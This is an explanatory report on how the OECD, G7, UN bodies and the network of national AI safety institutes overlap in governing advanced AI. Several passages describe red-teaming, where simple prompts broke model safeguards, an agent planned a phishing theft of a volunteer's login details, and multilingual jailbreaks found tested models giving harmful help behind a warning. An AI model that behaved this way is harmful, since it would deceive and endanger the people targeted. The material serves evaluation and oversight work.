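# How the AI safety institute network overlaps with OECD, G7 and UN bodies on AI

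## Which international bodies deal with the safety of advanced AI?

Six international bodies and processes deal, wholly or partly, with the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The oldest is a set of AI Principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries that works on economic policy. In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) opened its Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union (EU) taking part. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and a network of national testing institutes (the Network) both came out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Safety Report, experts review the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it might cause. In August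 2025 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly political meeting at which the UN Panel presents its findings.

The six bodies cover the same subject and none ranks above the others, an arrangement that scholars of international relations call a "regime complex". Other organisations, such as UNESCO and the Council of Europe, also work on AI, but mainly on ethics and human rights.

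### What "advanced" and "frontier" AI mean

The founders of these bodies never settled on one word for their subject. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the EU and published by the UK government, describes particular risks at the "frontier" of AI. It defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task, plus narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm, provided these match or exceed "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, a great many models now qualify, but if it means the time of reading, only a handful ever do.

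The G7 leaders used the term "advanced AI systems". Their code of conduct is for organisations that develop the most advanced of these, including foundation models (large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses) and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In the months after the second AI safety summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, Courtney Lang wrote for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that experts had no agreed distinction between a "frontier", an "advanced" and a "general purpose" model. In practice all three terms refer to the largest models of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

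The OECD and the UN cover much more than advanced AI. The OECD defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes a bank's credit-scoring software as well as a chatbot. The UN General Assembly chose a different scope, all AI outside the military domain.

### What an AI safety institute does

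An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. The UK set up the first one in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate models, do safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The paper argued that the state had to do some of the testing itself because most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only governments held.

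A few months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described several quite different ways to test a model. The one that takes the fewest resources is to put a set of questions to many models and score the answers automatically. On 101 microbiology questions, the institute's researchers found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023 models. Such tests cover many topics in little depth, so the institute uses the scores to decide what to examine more closely.

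The next activity is red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or get past its safeguards. Working with the firm Faculty AI, the institute found that simple prompts immediately broke the safeguards of the models it tried, and that more elaborate tricks took a couple of hours. "Human uplift" studies then test whether a person with the model does a harmful task better than a person with only existing tools, such as a search engine. This comparison matters most for policy, since a model that only repeats what a web search would find adds little danger. In early work, the institute found that models and web searches often gave about the same information, but that a model could sometimes coach the user through a difficulty.

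Finally, testers study agents, which are models that plan and act over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In one early demonstration, METR, a research organisation that specialises in such tests, gave an agent a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the exercise. The agent planned the theft, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. These results come from 2023 models, so they illustrate the method but do not show what current systems can do.

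The institute does not test every model. It chose models based on how accessible they would be and how dangerous they were likely to be, which it estimated partly from the amount of computation used to train them. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. It does not certify any system as "safe" or decide whether a company may release one. British ministers said from the start that the institute was not a regulator.

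The British body has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from "safety". CAISI remains the US federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). Both are still AI safety institutes in the sense used here.

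### From the OECD Principles to the UN resolution

The OECD acted first. In May 2018 one of its committees agreed to gather experts to develop principles for trustworthy AI, and on 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains five principles, one of which is "robustness, security and safety", and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and international cooperation. An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the organisation expects them to do their best to honour it. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and India, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the text.

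The OECD's governing Council revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system to clearly cover generative AI. At its ministerial meeting on 3 May 2024, it made larger changes, including a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents at that point, including the EU.

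At its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 set up a process to promote guardrails for advanced AI systems (National Law Review, 2023). On 30 October 2023, its leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct (the Hiroshima code) for organisations that develop such systems. The European Commission's summary, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), presents the code as voluntary guidance. In the statement itself, the G7 (2023) called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to continue the work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments and experts. The OECD now runs the questionnaire through which organisations report publicly on how they apply the code.

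The Bletchley summit opened two days after the G7 statement. Its Declaration, which both China and the United States signed, set out a shared view of the risks. The summit also produced an agreement to commission a scientific review. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the review's terms. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and provided the secretariat, which is housed in the British institute. A panel of government representatives would advise the writers, who were to summarise existing research, not do new research, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. They published an interim version in May 2024. The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), drew on 100 experts and an advisory panel with members from 30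 countries, the UN and the EU.

The third product came from a smaller meeting on the summit's second day, where ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. China did not attend. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments also planned to work towards shared methods and, where they could do so safely, to pass test results to other countries where a model would be sold.

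The Network grew out of that agreement. By the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore each had an institute, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit. At the summit, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to connect such bodies. Germany and Italy signed it and, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), were potential members until September, when the US government confirmed that the last place would go to Kenya. They are therefore represented only through the EU, while France has its own seat.

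The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. In their mission statement, the members described the Network as a "forum" for technical expertise and named four areas of joint work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and the inclusion of other countries (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Nearly every commitment includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member decides for itself what to share. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best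 practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Separately, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. This agreement on digital policy, annexed to the broader Pact for the Future, promised a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue but left the details open. The UN General Assembly set out the details on 26 August 2025, when it adopted without a vote resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies.

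The resolution sets unusually detailed rules for membership of the UN Panel. The Secretary-General runs an open call and proposes 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Each year the Panel must submit to the Assembly one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula long used in climate science.

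The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, academics and civil society for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The agenda begins with safe and trustworthy systems and also includes help for countries that lack computing power and skills, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, and the first regular session followed in Geneva in 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and set 1 July as the launch date for a preliminary report. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies' mandates when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session,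 which begins in September 2027.

| Body | Founded | Members | Legal basis | Secretariat or host | Main product | Has no power to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019; revised 2023 and 2024 | 47 adherents, including the EU (May 2024) | OECD Council Recommendation, not binding | OECD Digital Policy Committee | Principles and a definition of an AI system | Compel adherents to comply |
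| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023; code in October 2023 | Seven states and the EU | Leaders' statement; voluntary code | G7 presidency; OECD for company reporting | Hiroshima code of conduct | Compel a developer to join or comply |
| Safety Report | November 2023 | Independent experts; advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN and the EU (2025) | Statement by the chair of the Bletchley summit | UK AI Security Institute | Review of the scientific evidence | Recommend policy or regulation |
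| The Network | Announced May 2024; launched November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Statement of intent and joint mission statement | UK as coordinator since December 2025 | Joint tests and guidance on testing | Regulate companies or stop a release |
| UN Panel | August 2025 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | UN Secretariat | Annual summary report | Prescribe policy; cover military AI |
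| The Dialogue | August 2025 | All UN member states, with other stakeholders | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | UN Secretariat; Geneva and New York in turn | Co-chairs' summary | Make binding rules; cover military AI |

### Why governments kept adding bodies

The founders gave different reasons for acting. The OECD wanted a stable international policy environment in which people would trust and adopt AI. By 2024 it was also concerned about the number of national policies (more than 1,000 initiatives in over 70 countries and jurisdictions), and it revised the Principles partly to make them compatible. The G7 leaders wanted to manage the risks of new generative AI systems and to protect "the rule of law and democratic values".

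In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) gave two reasons for what the UK had started. He said that only the companies building new models were testing them, which had to change, and that governments needed a shared understanding that kept pace with the technology. His inspiration for the second was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When the U.S. Department of Commerce launched the Network with the State Department a year later, it hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation" and to minimise duplication of resources. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the UN Panel would supply "what's been missing – rigorous, independent scientific insight". According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025), he said the Dialogue would be a space where governments,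 industry and civil society could advance common solutions.

The wish for speed explains part of this. The OECD took a year to write its Principles, which was quick for an intergovernmental text, but its Council first changed them for generative AI only in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The G7 went from a summit to a code in five months. Sunak proposed the scientific review one week, the Bletchley countries agreed to it the next, and an interim report followed little more than six months later. A small group, or a host government willing to pay for a secretariat, can move at that pace. Speed doesn't explain the two UN bodies, because the UN took eleven months to get from the Compact to the terms of reference and almost as long again to reach a preliminary report.

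The UN includes countries that the other bodies leave out, because every state has a seat in the General Assembly. The OECD has no African member, and it also excludes China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. The Bletchley summit was broader, with China, India, Nigeria and Rwanda among the 28 countries, but the British government chose the guests. The Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America. The General Assembly resolution repeatedly provides for developing countries, from the choice of co-chairs to an appeal for donors to pay for their delegates' travel.

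Distrust of existing venues is harder to document, since no founder wrote it down. The official texts are respectful of those venues. The Bletchley countries resolved to work through "existing international fora", the Safety Report was to complement the work of the UN and the OECD, and the Network's members credited both the OECD and the G7 process in their first statement on risk assessment. The UK's conduct gives a better clue. Sunak told the summit that critics had been wrong to oppose inviting China, and in the same speech announced a testing agreement among "like-minded governments" that did not include it. Apparently the UK trusted a broad group to discuss the science but only a narrow one to handle unreleased models. Guterres's remark about what was missing is also hard to reconcile with the first full Safety Report, which had a UN representative on its advisory panel. That report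 appeared in January 2025, seven months before the General Assembly set up the Panel. One plausible reading is that what was missing was a report produced by a body that all states had a say in choosing, since Britain had commissioned the Safety Report and chosen its chair, while the Panel's members are appointed by a vote in which every state may take part.

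## Which tasks overlap, and how can useful specialization be told from duplication?

The six bodies' work falls into three broad layers: technical testing, scientific assessment and political negotiation. AI safety institutes run experiments on models. The experts of the Safety Report and the UN Panel summarise the evidence, including test results. Governments meet in the G7, at the Dialogue or at AI summits to decide what they are willing to commit to.

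In principle, each layer informs the one above. An institute finds that a model gives a novice real help with a dangerous task, scientists weigh that finding against others, and ministers read the scientists' summary before they negotiate. Politicians also influence the layers below them, as when those at Bletchley commissioned the Safety Report.

Bodies in different layers can deal with the same subject without doing the same work. A diplomat in Geneva and an engineer in London may both work on AI-assisted cyberattacks, but neither could do the other's job. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued that AI governance would need a similar arrangement of several institutions, each with its own members, and that governments would more often adapt existing institutions than build new ones. Duplication is more likely where two bodies share a layer, as the Safety Report and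 the UN Panel do, or where one body works in several layers.

### Why the OECD fits no single layer

The OECD works in every layer. Its 2019 Recommendation is a political commitment by governments, and its staff do research that belongs with scientific assessment. Before the first Dialogue, the OECD sent the UN a description of its AI work, which includes studies of AI agents, open models and productivity, and a database of more than 2,200 policy initiatives (OECD, 2026). On the technical side, it keeps a catalogue of more than 1,000 tools and methods for making AI safer or more trustworthy, but it doesn't test models. It also runs the company questionnaire for the G7 and a monitor that uses language models to document AI incidents.

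The organisation can do all this because it combines committees of government officials, a permanent research staff and, through the Global Partnership on AI, more than 500 outside experts. The other bodies mostly keep these separate.

The OECD's work touches that of nearly every other body, so it has a strong interest in what the newer ones choose to do. In one short submission it asked the UN three times to avoid duplication, and suggested that the Dialogue's value lay in taking existing definitions, data and frameworks, many of them the OECD's own, to a wider audience. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), researchers at New York University, also call for less duplication, but they want the Dialogue itself to produce a global roadmap that identifies which institution should lead on which subject. They expect some resistance from those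 invested in the G7 process.

### Which bodies claim which tasks

Dividing the work by task gives more detail than dividing it by layer. The table is based on the bodies' founding texts and their own descriptions of their programmes. "Yes" means a body has taken on the task, and "partly" means it contributes but does not produce the main result. The AI summits have no column because they have no standing mandate.

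| Task | OECD | G7 | Safety Report | The Network | UN Panel | The Dialogue | More than one claimant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing evidence | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Testing models | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company reporting | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | **Yes**, by agreement |
| Incident collection | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
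| Principles | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Political agreement | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | **Yes** |
| Capacity-building | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | **Yes** |

Only the institutes in the Network test models, and only the OECD has taken on collecting incidents. Each of the other five tasks is claimed by at least two bodies, although the overlap is often smaller than it appears in the table.

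Company reporting is the clearest case of two bodies sharing a task without duplicating it. The G7 wrote the code that companies report on, and the OECD runs the questionnaire they answer. Both bodies have also written principles, but the OECD's are for governments and everyone who develops or uses AI, while the G7's are for developers of the most advanced systems.

The mandates overlap most in reviewing evidence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the Safety Report as a work that "synthesizes current knowledge on AI risks and mitigation techniques". Later that year, the UN General Assembly asked its Panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel's subject is wider because it must cover opportunities as well as risks, but both groups read the same literature on the dangers of advanced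 AI and summarise it for governments.

Testing could also become an area of overlap. Camelli and de Mooij describe the UN Panel as a body that collects safety data and defines methods for evaluating models, and they propose a global testing framework that the Panel would help write. The General Assembly gave the Panel no such task, and if the Panel set test methods, it would be doing the institutes' work.

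The Dialogue has a weaker mandate for reaching political agreement than the G7, whose leaders can adopt a text whenever they agree on one. Governments don't negotiate at the Dialogue, but the General Assembly asked the co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These would feed into the UN's review of the Global Digital Compact, so the Dialogue may come closer to negotiation.

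"Capacity-building" covers several different jobs. The OECD mainly means help with writing policy, and it held workshops with countries in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America to develop a toolkit for this. The UN resolution emphasizes access to AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use it. The Network's members want to include more countries in the science of testing. A government could need all three kinds of help, and none would replace another.

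Three bodies also claim an eighth task, making national rules compatible with one another, which would reduce the confusion that overlapping bodies cause. The G7 (2023) adopted an action plan for "interoperability" between tools for trustworthy AI, the General Assembly put the interoperability of governance approaches on the Dialogue's agenda, and the OECD describes making rules compatible as one of its services.

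Governments can avoid duplication if someone points it out early enough. A UN advisory body considered having new AI institutions publicly review international, regional and national AI policies at least every six months. OECD (2024) replied that it had kept a database of such policies since 2018, surveyed national officials for it every six months and published a review every year. The database then covered 70 jurisdictions. When the General Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue, it gave the six-monthly review to neither. The OECD's reply may not have influenced that decision, but the outcome is what one would hope for when an existing body already does the job.

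### How far the memberships overlap

Overlapping tasks matter more when the same governments belong to each body, because they pay for the work twice and can choose which body does it. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, is a convenient example.

The EU has to be counted separately because it takes part in the work of the OECD and the G7 without being an OECD member or one of the seven countries, and it is a non-voting observer at the UN. The nine remaining countries all belong to the UN. Seven belong to the OECD (all except Kenya and Singapore), and five belong to the G7 (Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

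China and India belong to the UN but not to the OECD, the G7 or the Network, so the UN is the only one of the four bodies where they can raise a matter. Kenya can choose between the UN and the Network, and five governments can choose among all four. These figures slightly understate the OECD's reach, because 46 countries take part in the Global Partnership on AI, which now works through the OECD.

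The bodies with the most members in common also have similar priorities, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study of a new organisation that China has proposed. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored 15 AI bodies and documents by adding up the emphasis each placed on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. The Network and the OECD Principles each scored -1.0, the G7 process -1.5, and the two UN bodies, treated as one case, 0. On a separate scale of membership breadth, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body, the Network scored 0.25, the G7 0.30, the OECD 0.50 and the UN 1.

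The scores depend on the researchers' reading of founding texts, which can go out of date. The researchers gave the OECD Principles 0 out of 2 for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, although the OECD has since begun its policy toolkit with developing countries. Still, the broad pattern matches the membership count, with the OECD, the G7 and the Network close to one another and the UN bodies further away.

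### Regime complexes and forum shopping

The term "regime complex" comes from a study of plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take a seed or a clipping and breed from it. Over the twentieth century, governments declared plant genetic resources national property and allowed companies to own the crops and drugs derived from them. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), traced this change through five separate sets of institutions, including the World Trade Organization, the UN's food agency and the Convention on Biological Diversity. They called the five together a regime complex. An agreement in one institution did not automatically apply in another, and governments had never settled which would prevail in a conflict.

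Raustiala and Victor expected that in all such complexes, existing institutions would constrain the design of new ones and states would look for the forum most favourable to them. They also expected rules from separate negotiations to contradict each other in places, because no government can keep several negotiations consistent. Diplomats would then agree on vague rules and resolve the contradictions when applying those rules.

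Some of this is already visible in AI. The G7 gave its company questionnaire to the OECD instead of building a new secretariat, and the General Assembly kept the Panel and the Dialogue out of military AI when it created them, which avoids one possible clash of remits. Contradictory rules are harder to find. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a research agenda for the field, listed legal inconsistencies as a likely development because the major AI powers want different things. Much of the law on plant genes is in binding treaties, but none of the six AI bodies makes binding rules, so any contradictions between them are more likely to appear as rival definitions, questionnaires or test methods.

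The best evidence of forum shopping comes from trade. A government that objects to another country's trade measure can often complain either to the WTO or under a regional trade agreement that both countries have signed. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argued that governments choose according to how many of their trade partners they want the precedent to affect. Those that want it to affect all of them go to the WTO, those that want it to affect only regional partners file under the regional agreement, and those that would rather have no precedent don't file.

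The comparison is loose because the AI bodies have no courts and set no precedents, but governments can still make a similar calculation. A government that wants a norm among allies has reason to take it to the G7, and one that wants a norm for all countries has reason to take it to the UN. A government that wants no norm can send the subject to the forum least likely to produce one.

Governments' choice between venues can also divide the work usefully. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, found that the WTO's limits on coercive tactics outside the organisation push the hardest trade disputes into the WTO, while governments settle easier ones elsewhere.

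In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, negotiations moved to the OECD, and the Global Partnership on AI began in 2020. Moving the negotiations allowed its founders to create an institution, but its first members were mostly rich countries, and the UN set up its own scientific panel in 2025.

### Do competing institutions settle into a division of labour?

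In 2014, the political scientists Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude gave an optimistic account of competition between institutions. They reasoned that states belonging to two overlapping institutions can play one off against the other, but also benefit from both and would lose if competition wrecked either. These states therefore have reason to let each institution adapt and concentrate on what it does best. Over time, the institutions divide the work by subject or function without anyone planning it.

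The argument depends on shared members, because they have something to lose in both bodies. If it holds for AI, the count above suggests that a division of labour should be easiest among the OECD, the G7 and the Network, since five governments belong to all three. It should be harder between those bodies and the UN, since China, India and most developing countries belong only to the UN.

The evidence on AI so far is mixed. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes the existing arrangements as nascent and partially overlapping. An earlier study by Geith and co-authors, summarised by Guey and colleagues, covered more than 100 AI institutions and found that their functions differed only weakly. That is a poor sign for the division of labour, but the study ended before the newest bodies existed, and institutions may need many years to adapt.

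History suggests that conflicts between overlapping institutions can take decades to resolve. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that a patchwork of trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but only after decades of forum shopping and inaction. From 1987, countries encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol because these industrial chemicals could replace those that destroy the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are also powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to remove the contradiction with climate policy.

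### The case for and against one central body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether governments should put AI under a single institution. They wrote before the six bodies had taken shape, when only the OECD Principles existed. They found two clear arguments in favour. First, a central body has more political weight. The WTO, for example, became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Second, a central body is cheaper, since states don't have to pay for several secretariats or send delegates to several sets of meetings. This matters most to governments and civil society groups with little money.

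However, central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central bodies can also be brittle, because no alternative is in place if a single institution fails or companies gain too much influence over it. A set of separate bodies fails completely only if all of them fail at once. Institutions that demand a lot of their members also tend to have fewer of them. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

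Having many separate venues allows forum shopping, which can help both powerful and weaker actors. The United States has led most of the successful examples. Rich states, for instance, moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also used the tactic when they left a slow forum and got their ban through a new one.

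Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that the design of institutions matters more than their number, and that a badly designed central body would be worse than several separate ones. They recommended monitoring the separate bodies as they develop, asking whether they contradict one another, take steps to complement one another, and together fill gaps. They suggested that the OECD's policy observatory or a UN coordinating board might do this. Either would now be judging a group of competing bodies that includes its own parent organisation.

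### Four questions for judging the overlap

The table shows which bodies do the same task, but not whether they do it for the same users. According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's 2026 guidance document is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and laboratories that test models. The OECD's catalogue of tools is for anyone who works with AI. Both offer advice on how to check an AI system, but a specialist testing firm would learn little from a general catalogue, and a small business could hardly use the Network's document. Two reports that gave the same ministers the same findings in the same year would look more like duplication.

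If two bodies serve the same users, the next question is whether one uses the other's output. A second report would be worth having if the UN Panel started from the Safety Report's findings and spent its time on subjects that the Safety Report leaves out. Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggest measuring such links through citations, but a citation can be a mere courtesy. Better evidence would be that a body skipped some work because another had done it. Repeated work can still be useful, though, if the second group reviews the same evidence independently instead of copying the first. If it reaches the same conclusion, readers have more reason to believe it, and if it reaches a different one, they learn that the evidence is contested.

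*Do the bodies make conflicting demands?* Camelli and de Mooij write that the EU AI Act, the G7 process and the OECD Principles "diverge sharply" in standards, thresholds and enforcement. Much of that difference comes from comparing a law with voluntary texts, and a company can follow all three. A real conflict would resemble the case of hydrofluorocarbons, where complying with one agreement meant working against another. A milder and more likely problem is extra paperwork, with companies describing the same safety tests in different formats for different bodies. The OECD warns that differing definitions and reporting requirements raise costs for developers and users, though it supplies common definitions and so has an interest in saying this.

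States have little reason to change venue to escape AI obligations, because few are binding and a government that dislikes a voluntary code can simply ignore it. But changing venue can make inaction less politically damaging. A government under pressure to act can move the subject to a forum that cannot hold it to anything, and tell voters that talks are under way. Evidence of this would be a government that resists a commitment in one body while praising a weaker process on the same subject in another. Intent is hard to prove, but the evidence is stronger if the government began to favour the weaker process only after it faced a request under the stronger one.

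## What do the safety institutes do together that the other bodies cannot?

AI safety institutes in different countries can run the same test on the same model, compare results and find out why the scores differ. The OECD, the G7 and the UN bodies can't do this because they don't test models. Members of the Network have run three joint exercises of this kind, and in 2026 they published guidance on how to test. They test unreleased models separately or in pairs, and only when developers agree.

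### The three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two more for hacking |
| Tasks | Three public question sets | Over 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 hacking puzzles |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine, for fraud and leaks |
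| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Singapore, France and South Korea (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
| Who else took part | Other members advised | UK, EU, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

The institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 to have results to discuss at the Network's first meeting. They cared more about the process than the scores, as Singapore's AI safety institute explained in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They knew that at least two of the three were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

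On one benchmark of school maths word problems, GSM8K, the UK, US and Singapore institutes all gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore even used the same examples, but Singapore measured 89.9% correct, against 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to their software, which set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number from the text in different ways. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

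The gap on SQuAD 2.0 had a different cause. This reading comprehension benchmark includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether the model invents something. The US institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3, on a 100-point measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. The US team spent extra time improving its instructions and let the model reason before answering, while the other two gave only basic instructions. The US therefore measured what the model could do with help, and the others measured something closer to its ordinary performance, so none of the scores was a mistake. But if a law had set a threshold of 80 on this test, the model would have crossed it only in the US. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across different ways of prompting.

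Only the US ran the pilot's multilingual test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and the next exercise was about languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes that exercise in full. Singapore AISI sent the translated prompts to two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A third model marked each response as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language at the participating institutes then marked the same responses. By the human marks, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The researchers didn't reveal which was which. Safeguards in other languages were usually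 slightly weaker than in English. They were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. At least one of the models responded acceptably to these only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

The judge model was a less reliable marker than the institutes wanted. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge had accepted the response because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The judge passed the answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human marker failed it because the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

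Some disagreements came from differences in national law rather than from software or judgement. Canada's team marked the Cantonese responses under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright in a poem by T.S. Eliot, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt did not test for infringement there. Two institutes can therefore run the same test correctly and reach different but valid verdicts.

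Singapore did most of the work in this exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of AI evaluation in Africa, classes the arrangement as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's institute labelled the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them, but it didn't choose the models or define the measures, and the study found no record that Kenya had a right to repeat the test. Kenya did more in the July 2025 exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks and their simulated tools.

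That exercise tested agents, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. In the fraud and data-leak part, which Singapore led, the two agents passed about 46% and 23% of their tasks on average. Not all of the failures were harmful, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in this kind of technical failure. Translation added errors, for example when translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. The two judge models disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% and 23% to 41% of tasks, more often than in the earlier exercise.

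In the hacking part, which the UK led, three institutes changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. They used puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system and find hidden text. The choice of puzzle set affected the score most. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score but not the other's.

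One model reached its text limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set, but doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. The researchers inferred that the model was failing because it used the text inefficiently, not because it needed more.

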